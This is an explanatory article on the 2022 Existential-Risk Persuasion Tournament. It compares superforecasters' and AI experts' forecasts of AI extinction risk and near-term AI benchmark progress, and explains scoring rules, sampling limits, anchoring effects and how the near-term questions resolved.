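# Near-Term AI Progress Forecasts and Extinction Forecasts in the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

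## How the 2022 tournament worked and whom it compared

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were domain experts who had worked on or studied AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The others were superforecasters, generalists with highly accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within about two years. Philip Tetlock, the University of Pennsylvania psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, led the research team. Participants estimated the probability of disasters as far off as 2100. They also forecast dozens of nearer-term, more ordinary quantities, including the scores AI systems would reach on standard tests.

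Superforecasters and experts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. The groups were much closer on most of the near-term AI questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found a similar mismatch among the strongest believers in AI risk, who made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is odd, because someone who thinks AI may become powerful enough to kill everyone would presumably forecast faster progress in the short term too.

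### Who took part

In the spring of 2022, Tetlock's team advertised for experts on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement, which has long been interested in existential risk, with an open call titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers wanted people who had studied such risks "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial. Two analysts independently sorted applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements.

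The published head counts conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's project page gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and other forum posts in the same series give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In one of those posts, Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, repeats the figure of 80 superforecasters but also tabulates how many forecasts each median is based on. The table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI extinction question, so the project page is right.

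About 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI, and the rest were general existential-risk specialists or experts in other fields. Of the AI experts, 29 answered the AI extinction question, so the 3% figure is the median of 29 forecasts, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is the median of 88. The experts were also a self-selected group, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They dropped out more often too. A reader of the full tournament report put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

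### The four stages

Participants first submitted forecasts and reasons individually. In the second stage, the organisers grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts in online teams, and let them revise their forecasts after discussion. The third stage merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of discussion and revision. In the last stage, the merged teams saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise their forecasts again. Clancy (2023) describes this process in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which uses the tournament's biological forecasts to weigh the costs and benefits of faster science. He estimates that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

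Each team also wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar sorts the AI arguments in these rationales under six headings. One is whether sufficiently advanced AI will arrive soon enough to matter. Optimists about progress pointed to recent results that had beaten predictions, and doubters replied that building ever larger models might stop producing gains. Another is whether AI could advance suddenly, for instance by improving itself. The other four have little to do with the pace of progress. They are whether any mechanism could kill everyone (doubters stressed the millions of people who live in remote places), whether an AI would have a reason to, whether its goals would diverge from those its makers intended, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems.

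Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views over the four months, despite the rewards for persuasion and the organisers' hope that the groups would move closer together. Several participants later suggested possible reasons in comments on FRI's announcement. One described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that such complex arguments could be conveyed in written comment threads, and a third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The final forecasts are close to the opinions participants started with, and most of the gap between the groups existed before the tournament began.

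### What the prizes rewarded

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid once the outcomes were known. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that an AI system will pass some test by the end of 2024, and Ben gives 20%. If a system passes, Ana's penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and Ben's is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so Ana wins. If no system passes, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.04, so Ben wins.

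Under this kind of rule, forecasters also minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. If Ana believes 70% and says so, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between her belief and her report. Statisticians call a rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy a proper scoring rule.

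Accuracy prizes fail for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Nobody can collect for decades, and nobody can ever collect if extinction happens. With probabilities this small, the penalty for misreporting is also tiny. By the arithmetic above, a person who believes 0.38% and reports 3% adds only about 0.0007 to their expected penalty, far too little to motivate anyone to think hard about the difference.

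For dates after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other people will forecast. Each participant gave a personal forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' median and a prediction of the experts' median. Suppose Carla's own forecast is 8%, and she predicts 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. Dev's own forecast is 0.5%, with predictions of 0.5% and 0.8%. If the actual medians are 1% and 5%, Carla gets the better score because both of her predictions were closer. Her own forecast does not affect her score, even though it is far from both medians.

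Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the usual argument for why reciprocal scoring should encourage accuracy. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on, since they cannot agree on another in advance. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found some experimental support for this in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They randomly assigned forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or a proper scoring rule on questions with checkable answers. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock and two colleagues (2022) argued for extending the idea to things that nobody can score objectively, such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a policy would reduce a risk.

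A forecaster can do well under this method by knowing how a particular group thinks, even if the group is wrong, and the 2021 experiment is no guide to the method's accuracy eighty years out. The 0.38% and 3% figures are medians of personal forecasts, which did not affect participants' pay. Participants had only an indirect incentive to get those forecasts right, because they had to think about the question in order to guess what other careful people would say.

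The last set of payments went to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted their peers' forecasts. FRI treats these skills as possible early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster, but this conjecture can't be tested until the later questions resolve.

### What the questions asked

Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172. The larger count probably includes each date as a separate question, since participants often forecast the same event for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

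The AI questions ranged from near-term technical progress to human extinction. Participants forecast the best scores that AI would reach on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They also forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students. Three further questions covered inputs to AI progress: the price of computation, developers' spending on the largest single training run, and training efficiency, or how quickly the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance would fall. Researchers use these same quantities to model when powerful AI will arrive.

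Two questions asked directly when advanced AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. One defined "advanced AI" as a single system that passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. The other asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a prominent writer on the dangers of machine intelligence, would affirm that AGI exists.

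The remaining AI questions were about harm. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the population below 5,000. Because extinction is far more severe, a forecaster can give a sizeable probability to catastrophe and a tiny one to extinction without contradiction.

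FRI summarises each group by its median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If five people say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 50%, the median is 0.4%, while the average is about 10.5% and depends almost entirely on the 50% answer. The median is the safer summary for forecasts this scattered, though it hides how widely they vary. Comparisons between small probabilities usually use ratios, and an order of magnitude is a ratio of ten. The gap between the AI experts' and the superforecasters' extinction forecasts is only 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio is about eight, or 0.9 orders of magnitude.

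Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and before the surge of investment that followed. This timing matters for the level of the forecasts and much less for the gap between the two groups, because both worked with the same public information. Between November 2022 and February 2023, FRI sent participants an unpaid postmortem survey. It included questions, absent from the tournament, about the chance of extinction if AGI, or AI with a comparably drastic economic effect, arrives by 2070.

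### The capability-belief hypothesis

The most natural explanation of the extinction gap is that people give high estimates because they expect faster AI progress. Call a belief about how fast AI will improve, or when it will reach a given level, a capability belief. The hypothesis is easier to examine with the estimate split into two factors:

P(AI extinction by 2100) ≈ P(advanced AI arrives by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, given that it arrives)

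Take an invented pair of forecasters who agree that advanced AI, once it exists, would carry a 4% chance of extinction. One thinks its arrival by 2100 is 80% likely and the other 10%. Their extinction estimates are 3.2% and 0.4%, a ratio of eight that comes wholly from capability beliefs. Now take a different pair who both put arrival at 80%, but of whom one sees a 4% chance of extinction afterwards and the other 0.5%. They too end at 3.2% and 0.4%, and here capability beliefs contribute nothing. The headline numbers cannot tell these pairs apart. (Timing also leaks into the second factor, because AI that arrives in 2035 has more years before 2100 in which to do harm than AI that arrives in 2090.)

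Other evidence can show which pair the real groups resemble. If they resemble the first, the experts should have forecast markedly faster progress on benchmarks and earlier arrival dates, and individuals who expected quick progress should have given high extinction estimates. The gap should also shrink when everyone assumes the same arrival date. If they resemble the second, the two groups could agree about every benchmark, see the results come in, and still give extinction estimates that differ by a factor of eight.

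## What each group forecast in 2022, from benchmark scores to extinction

The AI experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on almost every question. On most of these questions, the gap between the groups was smaller than the eightfold gap in their extinction forecasts, though how much smaller depends on how it is measured.

### The median forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast, with the number of people who answered in brackets (a range where it varied between dates). "All experts" includes the AI experts. The first four rows show the probability each group gave to the result AI systems later achieved, the measure the Forecasting Research Institute uses in its review of the resolved questions.

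| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance given to the MATH score later reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | – |
| Chance given to the MMLU score later reached | 7.2% | 25% | – |
| Chance given to the QuALITY score later reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Chance given to Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | – |
| Operations per dollar of computing hardware, 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ (31–32) | – | – |
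| Spending on the largest training run, 2024 | $35m (31–32) | – | $60m (14–19) |
| Yearly growth in that spending, 2024–2050 | 6.4–11% | – | 5.7–19.5% |
| Yearly gain in training efficiency, 2024–2030 | 1.2–1.6 times | – | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Year advanced AI arrives | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (9) | 2046 (23–24) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 9% (5) | 3% (12–15) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 46% (5) | 45.5% (12–15) |
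| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% (27–32) | 87% (5) | 85% (12–15) |
| World output grows over 15% in some year by 2100 | 2.75% (34) | 25% (5) | 16.9% (10) |
| Same question, postmortem survey | 3% (78) | 5% (23) | 10% (58) |
| AGI by 2070, postmortem survey | 13% (78) | 20% (23) | 25% (59) |
| Transformative AI by 2070, postmortem survey | 3.75% (78) | 15% (23) | 16% (58) |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% (88) | 12% | – |
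| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (88) | 3% (29) | – |

The arrival forecasts come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), and the figures on hardware prices from her *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023). The expert figures on spending and efficiency come from her *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (2023), which pools all the experts because only five to seven AI specialists answered those questions. For spending growth and efficiency, the table shows a range from the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles (pessimistic) to the median of their 95th percentiles (optimistic).

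The groups' forecasts were closest on benchmark scores for 2030. Astral Codex Ten quotes FRI as finding "little or no separation" between them on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The AI experts still put two to four times as much probability on the results that AI systems later reached, because of differences in the tails of the forecasts, which are explained below.

The 14-year difference between the forecasts for advanced AI, 2060 and 2046, is small compared with the uncertainty within each group. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' ran from 2029 to 2100.

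Forecasts about powerful AI depended more on how the question was worded than on which group answered it. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. But in the postmortem survey, their forecasts for 2070 were 13% for AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, and 3.75% for transformative AI (TAI), defined as AI that pushes world output in some year above 115% of its highest previous annual level.

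At least some respondents also contradicted themselves by giving an event a lower probability when it had more time to happen. The superforecasters gave this kind of growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and the experts gave it 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100. Hadshar reports a similar inconsistency on AGI. About 36% of experts rated AGI by 2070 as at least 50% likely, while about 61% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years. A gap of 1.5 or 1.6 times between the groups is therefore no bigger than the gap between two answers from the same experts.

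The growth question also shows how much a sample of five people can distort a comparison. The median forecast of the five AI experts who answered it during the tournament was 25%, nine times the superforecasters' 2.75%. When 23 AI experts answered it in the survey, their median was 5%, against 3% for the superforecasters. The survey offered no payment and involved no discussion, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better, but such a large drop suggests that 25% wasn't typical of AI experts.

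### Putting the gaps on one scale

For extinction by 2100, the ratio of the two medians is 3 / 0.38 = 7.9, a gap of 0.90 orders of magnitude.

Another way to compare the two forecasts is the odds ratio. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The AI experts' odds of extinction are 0.03 / 0.97 = 0.0309 and the superforecasters' are 0.0038 / 0.9962 = 0.0038, which gives an odds ratio of 8.1. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, evidence multiplies the odds, so a person at 0.38% would need to see evidence about eight times as likely in a world headed for extinction as in one that isn't to reach 3%.

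The next table applies the same calculation to the other questions, with the largest ratio first. It compares superforecasters with AI experts, except on spending, where it compares them with all experts.

| Question | Ratio | Orders of magnitude | Odds ratio | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over 15% by 2100, tournament | 9.1 | 0.96 | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| AGI by 2030 | 9.0 | 0.95 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
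| AI extinction by 2100 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5.6 | 0.75 | 6.3 | 9.9 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, survey | 4.0 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 3.7 | 0.57 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| MMLU score later reached | 3.5 | 0.54 | 4.3 | 17.8 |
| MATH score later reached | 2.3 | 0.36 | 2.7 | 12.1 |
| AGI by 2050 | 2.2 | 0.35 | 3.3 | 25.5 |
| QuALITY score later reached | 2.2 | 0.34 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
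| Largest training run, 2024 | 1.7 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Growth over 15% by 2100, survey | 1.7 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| AGI by 2070, survey | 1.5 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 7.0 |
| AGI by 2100 | 1.2 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 12.2 |

Two questions show a larger ratio than extinction, but both ratios depend on the answers of only five AI experts. For AGI by 2030, including all 12 to 15 experts who answered lowers the ratio from nine to three.

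The choice of scale also matters in the AGI rows. As the date moves from 2030 to 2050 to 2100, the ratio between the groups' forecasts falls from 9.0 to 2.2 to 1.2, while the gap in percentage points goes from 8 to 25.5 to 12.2. The groups therefore disagree most about 2030 by ratio and most about 2050 by percentage points. The ratio shrinks because probabilities stop at 100%. Once the superforecasters are at 74.8%, an expert's forecast can be at most 100 / 74.8 = 1.34 times as high. If the question were the chance that AGI does *not* arrive by 2100, the answers would be 25.2% and 13%, and the ratio would be 1.9 instead of 1.2. The odds ratio is 2.3 for either version of the question, which makes it the fairer measure here.

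Forecasts of disaster are far enough below 100% that one can be many times another. The superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe rises from 0.01% by 2030 to 2.13% by 2100, according to Hadshar, and an expert's forecast could be almost 47 times the 2100 figure before reaching 100%. Their median for extinction rises from 0.0001%, or one in a million, to 0.38% over the same period. Individual answers also vary widely at such small probabilities, with the superforecasters' initial estimates of extinction by 2030 ranging from zero to 21.9%.

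The extinction gap is nearly the smallest in the table when measured in percentage points, which makes it look trivial. Percentage points are the right unit for estimating how many lives a policy would save in expectation, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability of extinction. In a world of eight billion people, 2.6 points of extinction risk is about 200 million expected deaths. But percentage points are a poor unit for comparing beliefs about rare events. Forecasts of 0.1% and 2.7% reflect very different beliefs, yet they differ by the same 2.6 points as forecasts of 50% and 52.6%.

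Ratios have a different weakness. They grow large in the tail of a distribution even when two people hold similar views. Suppose Eva and Finn both forecast a benchmark score with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 10 points, and Eva's median is 65 while Finn's is 60. Eva gives a 69% chance to a score above 60, and Finn gives 50%, a ratio of 1.4. For a score above 80, the same forecasts give 6.7% and 2.3%, a ratio of 2.9. Two groups can therefore make very similar benchmark forecasts and still differ by a factor of two to four in the probability they gave to a surprisingly high result.

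Extinction is also a tail event, so comparing its ratio of 7.9 with the 1.2 for AGI by 2100 is a little unfair. The Olympiad question is a closer match because both groups also thought a gold medal in 2025 unlikely. The groups differed by 0.57 orders of magnitude on that question and by 0.90 on extinction, so the extinction gap is still larger, but by less than the comparison with AGI implies.

The groups disagreed about extinction mostly because they disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was. The AI experts' median for extinction was 25% of their median for catastrophe (3 / 12), and the superforecasters' was 18% (0.38 / 2.13). Roughly, the experts thought one AI catastrophe in four would cause human extinction, and the superforecasters thought one in six. The experts' median for extinction was 7.9 times the superforecasters', which combines a 5.6-fold difference in the medians for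 catastrophe with a 1.4-fold difference in the ratio of extinction to catastrophe. Dividing medians is crude, because the person with the median view on one question may not have it on the other. Still, the remoteness of island populations, which doubters stressed in the team discussions, seems to explain little of the difference between the groups.

### Why teams forecast low or high spending and efficiency

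Forecasts of the computing cost of the most expensive AI training run depended heavily on where people started. Hadshar found that low forecasters multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. High forecasters started with an upper limit, such as a technology company's budget or the share of national income spent on the Manhattan Project, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards it.

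Forecasters who expected low training costs cited recent history. One team thought that costs had hovered around $10 million for several years, and noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model from 2022, had cost about the same. Another pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million, while an earlier exponential trend would have put the largest experiment of 2021 between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Within a few more years, that trend would have reached $200 billion, beyond the budget of any company. Teams also thought money was getting tighter, with Meta and Google cutting costs, and one suspected that the recent spending had been partly for show.

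Other arguments were technical. DeepMind's Chinchilla project had shown in 2022 that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that there would not be enough text to train models above roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and expected GPT-4 not to be much bigger than Chinchilla. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models would then offset the cost of any growth in size. Some forecasters thought developers would build AI from many separately trained modules, so total spending could rise a great deal while each run stayed small.

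Forecasters at the high end expected AI to make money and developers to spend more as it did. They saw strong competition among wealthy companies. They also thought a government megaproject was possible, perhaps driven by rivalry between the United States and China. Another possibility was that AI would speed up AI research or the whole economy, in which case there might be no meaningful limit on spending.

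These arguments did affect the experts. Their forecasts for spending in 2030 started far above the superforecasters' but fell after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. This question was an exception, because in general neither side persuaded the other.

The superforecasters' forecasts imply slow growth in spending on the largest AI training run. Their median for 2024 is $35 million, and Hadshar infers a doubling time of 8.4 years from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050. That is 3.1 doublings over 26 years, or a factor of about 8.6, which puts the largest training run of 2050 at roughly $300 million. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that spending had been growing by between 34% and 91% a year. Even at 34%, $35 million becomes $300 million in a little over seven years. Neither the superforecasters' range nor the experts' overlapped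 with Epoch's, and the two groups were much closer to each other than to the historical trend.

Training efficiency had a more precise measure. OpenAI tracked how much less computation newer systems needed to match AlexNet, a neural network that set a new standard in image recognition in 2012. By May 2019 they needed 44 times less. One team extrapolated this trend directly. A 44-fold improvement in seven years implies a factor of 44^(4/7) = 8.7 in four years and 44^(10/7) = 222 in ten. Applying this growth from 2020 gives 44 × 8.7, or about 380, by 2024 and about 9,800 by 2030.

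Most forecasters expected a slowdown. The superforecasters' median implies that the computation needed would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030, which multiplies efficiency by about 13 over the six years. The extrapolation implies about 26. Forecasters who expected a slowdown said that a 44-fold gain is hard to repeat, that there may be a minimum amount of computation needed to learn to classify images, and that researchers now cared more about building very large models than about efficiency. They also noted that nobody was submitting new results to OpenAI's public tally, so the measured figure might stall even if the technology kept improving. Teams arguing against a slowdown said that the field was young, that developers short of computing power would have to use it more efficiently, and that several published image classifiers already seemed to use much less computation than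 the official record-holder.

In one team forecasting hardware prices, five of the eight forecasters took their baseline from an out-of-date Wikipedia article, and some predicted future prices worse than chips had already reached. The team concluded in its write-up that its forecast was faulty for every date.

### What the differences in inputs imply for arrival dates

Hadshar entered each group's forecasts of spending, efficiency and hardware prices into the Direct Approach, a model from Epoch that estimates how much computation a transformative system would need and when developers could afford it. The median arrival year was 2065 with the superforecasters' forecasts and 2052 with the experts'. This 13-year gap is close to the 14-year gap between the dates the groups gave directly for advanced AI. With Epoch's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, the median year was 2036.

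The growth rate of spending affected these results most, closely followed by the rate of efficiency gains. The starting level of spending hardly mattered, so the difference between $35 million and $60 million, the most quoted result from this group of questions, has almost no effect on when the model predicts powerful AI.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed much less about the model's inputs than about the probability of TAI by 2070. The model gives a probability of 53% with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts', a ratio of 1.2. When asked for the probability directly in the postmortem survey, the superforecasters said 3.75% and the experts 16%, a ratio of 4.3. The superforecasters' direct answer was 14 times lower than the model's result from their own inputs, and the experts' was 4 times lower.

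However, Epoch's model and the survey define TAI differently, and the survey's threshold of 15% growth in a year is demanding. Hadshar also doubts that the participants would have accepted the model's assumptions. Still, her exercise with an older model by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supports the same conclusion. Cotra estimates the computation needed for TAI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Her own inputs gave a 46% chance that this computation would be affordable by 2050, while the superforecasters' inputs gave about 20%. Hadshar says the experts' median inputs gave similar results.

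Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, interprets the agreement on benchmarks similarly in an account of the tournament that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He suggests that much of the dispute is over whether a rising score is a sign of growing general intelligence or only of systems getting better at a narrow task. Forecasts of scores and spending don't capture this kind of belief about capabilities.

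### Whether the comparison is really between experts and generalists

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, which is a weak basis for any claim about specialists, including how they differ from generalists. If the five were a random draw from a larger population of AI experts, the chance that all of them would fall above that population's median is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, and the chance that all would fall below it is the same. The range from their lowest answer to their highest would therefore miss the true median one time in 16. With 29 people, as on the extinction question, the range from the ninth-lowest answer to the 21st-lowest would contain it about 97% of the time.

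The five also disagreed widely. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of the AI experts' answers to the Bostrom question tripled over the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%. The medians for all experts are almost identical to those of the five for 2050 and 2100, and for advanced AI the nine AI experts and the full group of 23 or 24 both have a median of 2046. These matches give the AI experts' figures only limited support, because the larger groups include the smaller ones. The AI experts' 9% for 2030 has no such support.

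Another worry is that the forecasts may reflect who signed up. Many more of the experts than of the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, whose members had been discussing AI risk for years. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that anyone with a demanding job who commits to months of forecasting extinction is probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, whereas superforecasters take part in forecasting projects anyway.

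Outside comparisons suggest that the tournament's results depended on who took part. Hadshar lists three earlier surveys of AI researchers, whose median dates for machines that outperform humans at every task were 2060, 2061 and 2068. Those dates are closer to the superforecasters' 2060 for advanced AI than to the tournament experts' 2046, although outperforming humans at everything is a harder test. Generalists vary just as much. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, more than three times the figure from the tournament's AI experts. Samotsvety used a different definition and made its forecast after ChatGPT's release, but a tournament with other experts and other generalists could easily have found the generalists expecting advanced AI sooner.

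Selection explains less about the pattern across questions. The experts' forecasts for the 2030 benchmarks did not differ greatly from the superforecasters'. The gap should have been much larger if the experts had simply been enthusiasts who expected AI to do everything sooner. The two groups disagreed more about the consequences of powerful AI than about test scores.

It is also unclear which group knew more about the most important question, the risk of extinction from AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitics, which has many precedents and is somewhat familiar to any newspaper reader. AI is more technical, and there are no past superhuman machines from which to work out a base rate. This favours the AI experts. Their critics answer that an AI would have to win some kind of struggle against governments and armies to kill everyone, and that training language models gives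 a person no special insight into that. Both points seem right, so neither group seems to have been expert in the whole problem.

McCluskey had a lower opinion of the participants as a whole. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he met nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. FRI, however, says its expert sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories and universities. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

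### Anchoring and effort

The organisers gave participants background material on AI risk that included seven earlier estimates: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. One critic noticed that four of the seven estimates were 5% and that the AI experts' median, 3%, was close to that. He suspected that the experts had been reluctant to stray from 5% and that the superforecasters were better at resisting anchoring.

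In FRI's own survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one question format and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. The second format used odds instead of percentages and showed different example probabilities. An FRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that the effect of question format was probably much weaker in the tournament, because most of the experts had thought about these risks beforehand and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The critic answered that an effect far smaller than 750,000-fold could still be larger than the gap between the groups.

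Anchoring alone doesn't explain the gap, because both groups received the same material and the superforecasters' final figure was still only a thirteenth of 5%. Anchoring also may not have pushed everyone upwards. One participant who had put AI extinction at 22% thought that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the pessimists' view and hadn't wanted to exceed it. It is safest to put little trust in the experts' exact figure of 3%. Nobody knows how far the question format moved either group's figure, but a trial that randomly gave some forecasters odds and others percentages would measure the effect.

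Several participants complained that others had put in little effort. One, whom the organisers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, said that he wasn't one and that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. He also said that a member of the group believed humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. McCluskey blamed the tournament's design, which asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to argue about a few central questions, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability.

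A minority of absurd answers has little effect on a median. Astral Codex Ten also checked the groups on questions with a long historical record. For a natural pandemic severe enough to count as a catastrophe, past centuries suggest about a 20% chance by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and modern medicine is a defensible reason for the lower figures. Random carelessness would blur a difference between two groups rather than create one. A careless habit that always leans the same way could create one, such as writing down a tiny number for any disaster that has never happened. Superforecasters might have been more prone to that habit, since it usually works well in ordinary tournaments.

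An open-review project posted outside evaluations of the working paper in July 2024, and the reviewers wanted more statistical metrics and formal inference. After the paper appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025, the project used a language model to compare the two versions. It concluded that some changes might reflect the reviewers' comments but that the final version did not address several of their larger requests, including the one for more metrics and formal inference. The project acknowledged that this comparison could be mistaken and that the requests might not have been warranted.

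The working paper published confidence intervals for its medians. For total extinction risk by 2100, from all causes, the upper end of the interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for domain experts. These intervals show how much a group's median would move with a different sample of similar people. They don't show how unsure each forecaster was, and they don't correct for an unrepresentative group. They do make it unlikely that an eightfold gap between groups of 88 and 29 people arose by chance. No similar assurance is available for the AI experts' forecasts of AGI, so the data are thinnest on the side of the comparison meant to measure beliefs about progress.

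## How the near-term AI questions turned out

AI improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off than the AI experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including one on each of the three benchmarks and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute scored all 38 in a September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On average, the AI experts had given the four AI results a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

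### From percentiles to probabilities

Hadshar explains that on numerical questions such as training costs, participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecasts. If someone's 75th percentile for a test score is 70, they think there is a 75% chance that the score will be below 70.

Probabilities for values between a forecaster's stated percentiles come from linear interpolation. Suppose Greta's five percentiles for a benchmark score are 45, 55, 62, 70 and 85, and the best AI system then scores 80. That score is two-thirds of the way from her 75th percentile (70) to her 95th (85), which puts it at percentile 75 + (2/3 × 20) = 88.3. Greta therefore gave an 11.7% chance to a score of 80 or higher. The chance she gave to exactly 80 would be a poor measure of her forecast, because any single score is unlikely even when the forecast is excellent.

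This doesn't work above the 95th percentile or below the 5th. If the score had been 90, Greta's answers would show only that she gave it less than 5%, and an analyst would have to assume a shape for the rest of her curve. The Olympiad figure may have this problem, because the superforecasters' 2.3% is below 5%. The AI experts' 8.6% is 3.7 times as high, but the ratio would be 2.2 if the right figure for the superforecasters were 4%, and 8.6 if it were 1%.

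### The four results

On MATH, a system has to produce the answer, so guessing scores almost nothing. The superforecasters' probability was 9.3% and the AI experts' was 21.4%. If these are read as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, the result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 79th percentile of the experts'.

In the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, users of the forecasting website predicted the best score on the same benchmark at two dates. The best score at the first date, in 2023, was 69.6%. In March 2025, the users' median forecast for the second date, that summer, was 97.2%. If that forecast was right, the best system's error rate fell from 30.4% to 2.8% in about two years.

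Of the three benchmarks, MMLU had the widest relative gap between the two groups. The superforecasters gave a 7.2% chance of a result at least as high as the actual one, and the AI experts gave 25%. On QuALITY, the figures were 20.1% and 43.5%, so the actual result was only slightly above the AI experts' median forecast.

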